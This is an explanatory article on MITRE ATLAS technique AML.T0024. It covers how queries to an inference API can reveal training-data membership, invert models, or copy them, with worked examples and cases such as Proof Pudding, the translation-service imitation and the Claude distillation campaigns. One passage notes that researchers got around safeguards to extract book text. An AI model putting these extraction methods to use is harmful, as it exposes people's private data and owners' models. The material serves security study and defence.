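# Exfiltration via AI Inference API (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0024)

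## What is AML.T0024, and where does it sit in MITRE ATLAS?

Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It covers attacks in which someone gets private information out of a model by sending it queries and studying the answers, without needing to break into anyone's computers. The information may be about the training data, such as whether a particular patient's record was included or what the record contained. An attacker who collects enough answers can also train a second model on them to make a working copy of the original.

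MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams know it mainly for ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave inside corporate networks. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) applies the ATT&CK format to AI.

### Origins and structure

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that they wrote it for security analysts and structured it like ATT&CK, which analysts already knew, so that they would not have to learn a second framework. Many analysts still thought of attacks on ML as a problem for the future, and 25 of the 28 businesses in a Microsoft survey lacked the tools to secure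 their ML systems.

*Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (Siva Kumar, Anderson, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), a draft from the month before the launch, had already described the situation that AML.T0024 assumes. The attacker has no access to the training data, the algorithm or the source code, and can only send queries and observe responses. The draft's list of possible attacks included one line each on membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data), model inversion (recovering secret features that the model uses) and model stealing (building a functional equivalent of the model).

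The new name came with version 2.0 in spring 2021. In *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, Eidson quotes Mikel Rodriguez, then director of MITRE's AI & Autonomy Innovation Center, as saying that "most AI systems remember and reveal too much", a fair description of the weakness behind AML.T0024. ATLAS had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened that June (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Many recent additions concern language models and AI agents. MITRE now publishes a new release every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so wording and ratings can change quickly. The current definitions and ratings below come from release 2026.07 (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), which has edits dated as late as 31 July 2026.

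ATLAS takes its vocabulary from ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as Exfiltration (AML.TA0010). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, marked by three extra digits, as in AML.T0024.002. AML.T0024 has three sub-techniques. The data file links these entries by type. A technique "achieves" a tactic, a sub-technique "specializes" a technique, and a case study, which describes a recorded incident, "employs" techniques in numbered steps, each leading to the next. Mitigations are defensive measures, and they are linked to the techniques they are meant to hinder.

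In the July 2026 ATLAS release, 14 of the 16 tactics cross-reference an ATT&CK tactic. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are both relevant to where AML.T0024 sits in the framework.

### What an inference API returns

Inference means running a trained model on new input, and an inference API is the interface through which users send inputs and receive outputs. The outputs depend on the model and on how much the operator chooses to reveal.

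The simplest output is a label, such as "benign" from a classifier for photographs of skin lesions. Many classifiers can also return a confidence score for each category, which is the model's estimate of that category's probability (for example, benign 0.9132, malignant 0.0711, unclear 0.0157). A language model returns text, which it produces piece by piece, and some services also return the probabilities it assigned to the pieces.

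Scores give an attacker far more information than labels do. With three categories, a label alone can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Three scores that add up to one, given to four decimal places, have roughly 50 million possible combinations and can carry at most about 25.6 bits. Real models use far fewer combinations, so the true gap is smaller, but the label still omits differences that appear in the scores. For example, two lesions may both be labeled "benign", one with a score of 0.9998 and the other with 0.6104.

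Users often do not need that detail. ATLAS has a separate technique, Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063), for finding outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need in order to function and that the operator did not intend for end users. These outputs can appear in logs or in the API's responses. The 2020 draft suggested giving confidence scores fewer digits as a future defence against model stealing.

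### The wording of the entry

MITRE created AML.T0024 on 13 May 2021, during the overhaul that produced version 2.0. The five-sentence description states that adversaries may exfiltrate private information through access to the inference API. It adds that models leak information about their training data, which raises privacy concerns because the data may include personally identifiable information, and that an attacker may also extract the model itself to steal intellectual property.

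Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) covers determining whether a data sample was in the training set. The definition also includes inferring "global characteristics" of that set. For example, an attacker might learn what share of a hospital's training records came from smokers without identifying any patient. MITRE mentions using statistics of the model's prediction scores or using a shadow model, which is a stand-in that the attacker trains and can examine freely.

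Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) covers exploiting confidence scores to reconstruct training data or sensitive features of it. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) covers making a functional copy of the model. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its inferences as labels to train a separate model offline. This works with whatever the API returns, including plain text, and MITRE lists avoiding per-query fees as one motive. Practitioners now often use the term distillation for training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it becomes extraction when the first model's owner has not agreed to it. The extraction entry does not use the term, but the newer AI Service Proxies entry (AML.T0008.005) does. That entry covers businesses that resell access to AI services, whose infrastructure attackers can use for large campaigns under AML.T0024.

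ATLAS labels all four entries as applying to predictive, generative and agentic AI. For inversion, that label seems too broad, because the definition relies on confidence scores and many chat services return only text. None of the entries lists references, so readers who want the evidence for a statement have to look in the case studies or the research literature.

AML.T0024 used to be titled "Exfiltration via ML Inference API". A copy of the data that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stored in November 2024 still has that name, along with "Invert ML Model" and "Extract ML Model". MITRE changed "ML" to "AI" later, probably by 9 April 2025, when it last edited the AI Attack Staging tactic under its present name. The exact date isn't clear from the technique's own record, which shows only the latest edit, from 27 May 2026. Older papers and security tools may well use the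 earlier title with the same identifier.

### Where it falls in an attack

An attacker first needs access to the model. ATLAS puts this under AI Model Access, the fourth of the 16 columns in its matrix, and two techniques there matter most for AML.T0024. AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) is direct access through the API, and is the one named in the text of AML.T0024. In AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), the attacker gets indirect access by using a product that contains a model, and may learn about the model or its inferences from logs and metadata.

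The queries and the copying then fall under Exfiltration, the fifteenth column. If the attacker was after the model, the sequence ends in the last column, Impact, with AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004). MITRE describes this harm as economic, because whoever holds the copy has unlimited use of the service without paying its owner. The case study on the distillation of Anthropic's model Claude (AML.CS0056) lists these three steps in this order, with some preparation before them and further harms after.

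The text of AML.T0024 connects extraction to a technique under Impact. It doesn't do so for the attacks on training data, membership inference and inversion, where it makes only the general remark about privacy. User Harm (AML.T0048.003), which covers harm to individual victims, would be a natural technique to link them to.

AML.T0024 fits slightly awkwardly under the Exfiltration tactic. MITRE took the tactic from ATT&CK, and the description still refers to techniques to "steal data from your network", command-and-control channels (the hidden links through which intruders direct machines they have compromised) and limits on the size of transmissions. That describes an intruder copying files out of a network. In AML.T0024, the model's owner provides every answer through an interface built for the purpose, and the attacker may be a paying customer. The attacker works out the private information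 from the answers taken together. Even when the accounts are fraudulent, as they were in the Claude case, the individual requests go through the normal interface.

Security tools that look for unusual file transfers out of the network will find little when an attacker uses this technique. MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, D3FEND, has a page for it, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, but the page has no digital artifacts attached yet. That may only be because nobody has done the mapping.

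### Techniques that look similar

Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) covers the theft of model files, datasets and other artifacts by traditional methods, and MITRE refers readers to ATT&CK for the details. An attacker who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model itself, while extraction through the API yields an imitation whose quality depends on the queries and on the training that follows.

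LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) is harder to separate from AML.T0024. It covers prompts that induce a large language model to reveal sensitive information, which may come from training data, from data sources connected to the model, or from other users. The last two are unrelated to what the model learned in training. For example, a chatbot that reads out a confidential file from a connected company database is leaking the database. But a prompt that makes a chatbot recite a private document from its training data fits both AML.T0057 and the general text of AML.T0024. Neither entry mentions the other. It is probably most workable to divide them by method, with crafted prompts under AML.T0057 and statistical inference from many outputs under AML.T0024, though MITRE does not state this explicitly.

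The closest overlap is with the techniques for building a proxy model, a stand-in for the target that an attacker can study offline. Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) includes methods that don't query the target, such as training a model on similar data or using an existing pre-trained one. Its sub-technique Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) does use queries, and MITRE describes the procedure in the same two sentences it uses for Extract AI Model. Attackers replicate a model to prepare a further attack, such as crafting inputs that cause the target to make errors, whereas they extract one for its own value.

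In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues instead separated model stealing from model replication by the quality of the copy, reserving "stealing" for copies about as faithful as the original. Microsoft also reported at the time that model stealing led to evasion, which means getting bad inputs past the model, and was not the attacker's end goal. Today's definitions would put such copying under AML.T0005.001. Classifying an incident therefore requires judging what the attacker wanted, and a count of cases filed under Extract AI Model will miss copies made to attack the original. The two groups are also linked, since MITRE names Train Proxy via Replication as a source of shadow models for membership inference.

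### Maturity ratings

The 2020 draft came with a warning that the matrix gave no way to prioritise risks. In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS added a maturity field, which helps a little by grading the evidence that a technique works. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has been effective in a red-team exercise (an attack staged by testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

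The grades for AML.T0024 and its neighbours in release 2026.07 are as follows.

| Identifier | Name | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0024 | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Exfiltration | Realized |
| AML.T0024.000 | Infer Training Data Membership | Exfiltration | Feasible |
| AML.T0024.001 | Invert AI Model | Exfiltration | Feasible |
| AML.T0024.002 | Extract AI Model | Exfiltration | Realized |
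| AML.T0025 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Exfiltration | Realized |
| AML.T0057 | LLM Data Leakage | Exfiltration | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0005 | Create Proxy AI Model | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0005.001 | Train Proxy via Replication | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0040 | AI Model Inference API Access | AI Model Access | Realized |
| AML.T0047 | AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI Model Access | Realized |
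| AML.T0048.004 | AI Intellectual Property Theft | Impact | Realized |

The top row grades AML.T0024 as Realized, most likely because of extraction alone, the only one of its three sub-techniques with that grade. Other parents in the file follow the same pattern. For example, Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) is Demonstrated although two of its three sub-techniques are only Feasible. A security team that filters the matrix for Realized techniques will find AML.T0024, but that doesn't mean ATLAS has a record of criminals reconstructing training data through an API.

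The Feasible grade reflects public evidence, and the privacy attacks would leave little of it, so the grade doesn't mean they are harmless or unlikely. For example, someone who wants to know whether one person's record was in a medical dataset might send a few ordinary-looking requests and never tell anyone the answer. Copying a commercial model is easier to notice because it may take millions of queries, and the attacker may then sell a rival product.

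## How can queries reveal a model's training data?

In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a record they already have was in the model's training data. For example, someone with a photograph of a neighbour's skin lesion could test whether a cancer clinic used it to train a classifier. If the test shows that the clinic did, they learn that the neighbour was a patient there.

An attacker can query a model to infer whether a particular photograph was in its training set. A model usually fits its training examples a little more closely than new ones, so it tends to give them higher confidence scores. But a very clear photograph gets a high score either way, so the attacker can learn little from a score of 0.99 without knowing what scores to expect in each case.

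### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found a way to infer whether a record was in a model's training data without seeing that data. They gathered records similar to the target model's training data and trained a set of shadow models, each on a different subset. They chose the subsets themselves, so they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They ran the records through the shadow models, labeled each set of scores "in" or "out" accordingly, and trained a second classifier to tell the two apart. They could then send any record to the target model and use the classifier to predict from the returned scores whether the target had trained on it.

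They tested the attack on models they had built from 10,000 shopping records with commercial machine-learning services. Its median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

MITRE names Train Proxy via Replication as a source of shadow models, but that technique only partly fits this method. A shadow model is useful because the attacker knows its training data, and it doesn't need to be a faithful copy of the target.

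### The likelihood-ratio test

The other route in the ATLAS entry uses statistics of the prediction scores. In the simplest version, the attacker sets one threshold and labels every record that scores above it a member of the training set. This produces false positives on easy records, which score highly whether or not they were in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by working out a separate expectation for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses shadow models as well, so it combines the two routes that ATLAS lists separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them with the record and half without, and notes the confidence p that each one gives to the record's correct label. They convert p to log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 1 so that a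 bell curve fits them reasonably well. They fit one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, and then compare the target's own score with both:

Λ = (probability density of s if the record was in) / (probability density of s if it was out)

A large Λ is evidence of membership in the training data. In an invented example with two photographs, every curve has a standard deviation of 1. The target gives both photographs a confidence of 0.9933, or log-odds of 5.0.

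| | Unusual photograph | Clear photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds from "in" models | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Average log-odds from "out" models | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Target's log-odds | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Λ | 90 | 0.98 |

The target's score for the unusual photograph is 90 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not. The same score for the clear photograph doesn't help determine whether that photograph was in the training set.

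Even with a ratio of Λ = 90, the photograph may still be unlikely to be in the training set. If the attacker initially put the chance at 1 in 1,000, this ratio raises it to only about 8%.

### Why false positives matter so much

Researchers used to report average accuracy, which can make a useless attack look better than a dangerous one. For example, two attacks might each be tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A is right 60% of the time on both groups, so it flags 600 members and 400 non-members. Attack B flags 100 members and one non-member. B's accuracy is only 55%, but 99% of the people it flags are members.

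The gap is wider in practice, because non-members usually far outnumber members. With 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, attack A flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the candidates it flags are members. Attack B flags 100 members and about 99 non-members, so about half are members. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. An attack that exposes a few people with high confidence is a privacy breach, even if it reveals nothing about the rest.

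### Membership inference on large language models

Large language models are harder targets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that these models train on huge datasets, often processing each text only a few times, so any one text leaves a weaker trace. Shadow models are also impractical for most attackers, who can't afford to train one large language model, let alone a hundred.

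Many researchers therefore turned to attacks that need less computation and no shadow models, and some reported good results. In a 2024 review listed in the Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing*, Meeus and colleagues explained why those results may be misleading. In most of the tests, researchers guessed after a model's release which texts had been in its training data and which had not, for example by taking texts from before and after its training cutoff. Older and newer texts differ in topics and vocabulary, so an attack can score well just by distinguishing older texts from newer ones.

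In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training more than 4,000 models themselves. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each model learned from a random half of a pool of web texts, so members and non-members came from the same source. The researchers then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack, scoring each text by its loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts it).

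They reported the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With ordinary training, in which a model sees each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's AUC was only 0.553. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%.

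Repeating the training texts made the models leak more. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on half as many texts, twice each, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. However, the attack did not improve as much at the lowest false-positive rates, where it sometimes caught fewer members than before, so the gain is doubtful by that stricter measure.

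The attack was also unreliable on individual texts. For many, its result was close to chance and could change with the random order of the training data. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores were members, but so were half the texts in the whole pool. If only 1 in 100 had been members, the same rates of hits and false alarms would mean that only about 2% of the texts flagged as members were correctly identified.

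These experiments also gave the attacker help that a real one would rarely have: the target's architecture, its training recipe and texts from the same pool. An outsider would probably do worse on models like these. However, the largest model had only a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the results show no simple trend for predicting how bigger models would behave. In the ordinary runs, the AUC went up and down with size. With the amount of data held fixed, larger models leaked more.

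Someone with many related records can detect membership more reliably by pooling them. If membership shifts the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect is too small to see in one document, but over 1,000 independent documents the shift in the average is about three standard errors. A publisher could use this kind of test to check whether a company trained on its archive, but it is much less useful for learning whether a single patient's record was in the training data.

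### Global characteristics of the training set

ATLAS includes attacks that infer "global characteristics" of the training data under membership inference. Researchers call these attacks property inference. An attacker might want to know whether a lender's training data came mostly from poor neighbourhoods, not who the individual borrowers were.

Shadow models work here as well. The attacker trains one group of them on datasets with 10% of borrowers from poor neighbourhoods and another on datasets with 60%, sends both groups the same queries, and trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. The attacker then uses the classifier to see which group the target's outputs resemble. The attack usually harms the organisation, because a competitor may learn about its customer base or data sources, and removing names from the records does little to prevent this. Since ATLAS gives both attacks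 the same identifier, readers of a report that cites only AML.T0024.000 can't tell whether individuals were at risk.

A model can also leak information about private records it never trained on. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany et al., 2026) examines the case where developers use a private dataset to choose which public data to train on. Models trained only on the chosen public data still leaked who was in the private dataset. ATLAS defines the attack by what is "in its training set", wording that doesn't cover such a private dataset.

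### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker can start without a complete record and work backwards from the model's output to an input, or to the missing part of one.

Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from two genes and details such as age and height. Their attacker knows the patient's real dose and non-genetic details, and tries to infer the patient's gene variants. The attacker runs the model with each possible variant, compares the predicted dose with the real one, and weights the result by how common the variant is.

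In a made-up example, a patient takes 22 mg a week, and the model predicts 38 mg for variant GG, 30 mg for AG and 22 mg for AA. If the variants have frequencies of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 mg, the probability that the patient has AA rises from 20% to about 64%. In the real experiment, the attack predicted the genes up to 22% more accurately than guessing from their frequencies. It was only about 5% less accurate than models the team had trained specifically to predict those genes.

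A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson et al., 2015) used the same approach to produce pictures of people's faces from face-recognition models trained on 400 photographs of 40 people. The attacker starts with a person's name and a blank image, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name until the score stops improving. The results were blurry, but skilled crowd workers could use them to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

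An attacker who can't see inside the model has to work out how to adjust the image by changing one pixel at a time and checking the score. Each photograph had about 10,000 pixels, so one round of adjustments takes about 10,000 queries. Membership inference may need only one query to the target, because the attacker does most of the work on the shadow models.

### Does inversion recover training data?

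Shokri and colleagues objected that inversion does not produce an actual training record. An attacker who searches for the input that best fits a label gets something like an average of the training examples with that label. For a face recogniser with one person per label, the average looks like that person. For a lesion classifier, the best-fitting "malignant" image would be a generic blotch rather than any patient's lesion.

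The warfarin attack raises a related objection. People with certain genes need lower doses of warfarin, and a model could learn that from any large group of patients. The attacker can then infer the genes of someone who was never in the training data. On this view, the leak comes from a fact about human biology, and the only way to prevent it is to not do the research.

The patient's genes are exposed whether the attack relies on their own record or other people's, and the patient may not care which. But this harm doesn't show that the model leaked its training data, which is what ATLAS says inversion does. A better test compares the attack's success on people inside and outside the training set. Fredrikson and colleagues did this in the warfarin study and found that the attack was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data. So the model leaked some information about individual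 records, but most of the attack's accuracy came from the general correlation.

The objection applies less to the face experiment, because each label stood for one person and the model had learned that person's face from photographs of them. The risk from inversion therefore depends a lot on what the labels represent. A model with one label per customer is a much better target than a model with three labels for the whole population.

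### Verbatim text from language models

Language models can even return parts of their training data word for word, which makes it much harder to argue that the attacker has found only an average.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The team gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. Two complied directly, but the team had to get around the other two's safeguards first. They then compared the output with the real book and counted only long, near-verbatim stretches, so that a few matching phrases would not inflate the result.

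Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. The book was also one of the most favourable cases for extraction. Most of the researchers' experiments on 11 books in copyright recovered 10% or less, even though they mostly chose titles that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised by another model.

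The 95.8% figure probably overstates the risk to a private document. Copies and quotations of a famous novel probably occur many times in web data, while a private email may occur once. The attacker also needs the opening words, which are easy to find for a novel. Still, the experiment shows that a commercial service can output long passages of its training data through its normal interface, and that safeguards did not reliably prevent this.

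Among their 1,000 top-scoring texts, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as a member of the training data and how easily it could be extracted. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable member, a 90% chance of success would have required about 230,000 attempts. A developer who tests for only one of these vulnerabilities can't assume that a good result applies to the other.

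### How ATLAS classifies these attacks

Taken literally, MITRE's score-based definition of Invert AI Model excludes the book experiment, even though the experiment reconstructed training data, because Ahmed and colleagues had only text to work with. The definition also fits poorly with the original warfarin attack, which used a predicted dose. It fits the 2015 face attack best.

LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) fits better because the team relied on crafted prompts, though an analyst could reasonably record AML.T0024 as well. If MITRE wants AML.T0024.001 to cover language models, as its platform labels imply, it could replace "confidence scores" with "outputs".

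The choice affects the maturity rating. In release 2026.07, MITRE rates Invert AI Model as only Feasible. If the book experiment counts as inversion, it should be enough to raise that rating to Demonstrated, because it ran against commercial services. LLM Data Leakage is already rated Demonstrated, so placing the experiment there would require no change. For inversion from scores, Feasible still seems right on the evidence here.

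Membership inference is graded Feasible, but it comes closer to Demonstrated. Shokri and colleagues attacked models on commercial platforms, but they had trained those models themselves on data they already held. Hayes and colleagues also built their own target models. A test against someone else's deployed model, with a reliable record of its training data, would make a stronger case for Demonstrated.

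None of the case studies in the July 2026 ATLAS release (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067) is linked to either sub-technique, so ATLAS offers no incidents that would settle the question. ATLAS grades LLM Data Leakage as Demonstrated, but in two cases of such leakage the secret came from a system connected to the model, not from its training. In AML.CS0024, researchers got an email assistant to leak addresses and phone numbers from its stored messages, and in AML.CS0067 a coding agent leaked an access key from the machine it was running on.

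## How can queries copy a model, and what do the ATLAS case studies show?

To extract a model, an attacker chooses inputs, which can be ordinary material such as sentences from Wikipedia. They send these to the target, save each input with its answer, and train their own model on the pairs as if every answer were correct. A developer who starts from scratch often has to pay people to label training examples, but the attacker gets labels for the price of the queries.

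### Calculating an exact copy

For some simple models, the attacker can skip the training and work out the parameters directly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from a set of numbers called features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two features, x₁ and x₂, the formula is:

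p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker chooses the features and sees p, but doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the bias b. Converting p to log-odds, as in the likelihood-ratio test for membership, turns this into a linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough. Here is an invented example:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
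|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −2. The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any input without sending another query. For the input (3, 1), the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the probability is 0.731.

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues copied the two-outcome models they tested with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, so 113 queries would have cost about six cents.

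Models with more parameters take more queries to copy. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that chose the same label as the original for 99.96% of test inputs. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no equation to solve, so the team used the confidence score to recognise which branch an input had ended up in and changed one feature at a time to find where the tree split. Copying two trees exactly on BigML, a commercial machine-learning service, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The team trained all the target models in their own accounts, so they showed what these services' interfaces allowed without copying anyone else's proprietary model.

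Hiding the scores makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. Suppose the API in the example above returns only "yes" when p is over 0.5 and "no" otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 1, the answer switches at x₁ = 2. An attacker who gets "no" at x₁ = 0 and "yes" at x₁ = 5 can keep testing the midpoint, and ten more queries locate the switching point to within about 0.005. The attacker learns the model's decisions but not its probabilities, because weights of 10 and −20 would give the same label as 1 and −2 for every input. In the 2016 tests, models copied from labels alone matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, but copying them took up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used scores.

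Extracting a model first can also reduce the number of queries needed for inversion. Tramèr and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model. Attacking the API directly took about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Extracting the model took 41,216 queries, after which they reconstructed all 40 faces offline. Extraction would have saved queries only for three or more faces.

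### Doing the task well and giving the same answers

A copy can be good because it does the task about as well as the original, or because it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Tramèr and colleagues measured how closely the answers matched, and noted that a copy could predict the truth better than the original and still match the original's answers poorly.

Suppose a lesion classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Another model with the same accuracy could make its 100 mistakes on different photographs, and the two would then disagree on 200. A copy that agrees with the classifier on 980 photographs must repeat at least 80 of the classifier's 100 mistakes.

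A company that wants to sell a rival product needs a model that does the task well and has no use for the original's mistakes, but someone trying to get malware past a detector needs to know which malware it wrongly passes. MITRE's definition of extraction covers both aims, describing a copy that will "mimic the behavior and performance" of the target, but it sets no minimum for either.

### Proof Pudding: copying an email filter

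Proof Pudding (AML.CS0008) is a copy of the filter in Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that screens companies' incoming mail. Security researchers at Silent Break Security made the copy, according to *ProofPoint Evasion*, a page on PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

The researchers noticed that Proofpoint left its model's scores in each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They chose one score, "mlxlogscore", as the training label. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, regardless of their order.

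With the copy on their own machines, they could look for words that moved the score. Words that improved it included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and words that worsened it included "software", "99" and "unsub". They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

The researchers had no inference API in the usual sense, but they could read the model's output in the email headers, where the product added it. The headers included a score from 1 to 999, which can carry almost ten bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a verdict of spam or not spam.

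NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the flaw's entry in the US government's database of security vulnerabilities, confirms that an attacker could build a "copy-cat" model from the headers. The entry lists the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", which seems a poor fit because the problem was that the product disclosed its scores. The case is good evidence that the method worked on a commercial product, but neither the entry nor the steps in ATLAS include how many emails were used, how closely the copy matched the filter, or how many malicious emails got through.

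### Imitating Google, Bing and Systran

The translation case (AML.CS0005) has much better measurements. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences for translation and trained models on the results, which were translated text without probabilities. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

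The researchers compared the copies with the originals using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation.

| Service | Original's BLEU | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 |

These scores are for news articles. The copies were still within 0.9 points on transcripts of talks, a kind of text the researchers had not used for the queries. The researchers also copied Google's Nepali-to-English service, using about 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia and two million from the web. That copy scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google's service and 15.1 for the best public system. An attacker could therefore gain a lot from copying a service for a language with few good translation systems.

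To test whether the copies gave the same answers as the services, the team scored each copy's translations against the service's own translations instead of human ones. The copies scored 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. In a separate laboratory test, a copy scored 69.7 against its target, while two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. That test used German-to-English translation, so its scores are only a rough guide and aren't directly comparable. The copies had picked up some of the originals' particular habits as well as the ability to translate.

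Wallace and colleagues then used the copies to look for inputs that would make the real services fail. Because they could see inside a copy, they could calculate which changes to a sentence would disrupt it most. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C. When they added a string of odd words to sentences, Bing dropped the string and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests.

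Most attacks that fooled a copy did not fool the original. For the two types of attack the researchers measured on all three services, between 11% and 23% of those that fooled the copy also fooled the original. Against Google, the rates were 22% and 17.5%, compared with 8.8% for attacks designed on a translation model that was not a copy of Google's. Copying therefore roughly doubled the success rate, though some attacks would have worked without it. A success rate of one in five is still useful to an attacker, who can generate thousands of candidates offline and may need only one to work.

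The ATLAS record exaggerates what the researchers had to know. In its first step, they use published papers to identify the services' datasets and architectures, then gather similar ones. But Wallace and colleagues write that they didn't know the services' architecture or training data. Such knowledge also made little difference in their laboratory tests, where a copy with a different architecture from its target, trained on sentences from a different source, came within 0.8 points of the target's BLEU score, though it needed three times as much data. Keeping its architecture secret would therefore give a company little protection from this attack.

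### The campaigns against Claude

Researchers carried out the first two cases. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from its model Claude to train their own models. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
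|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all the campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a busy customer.

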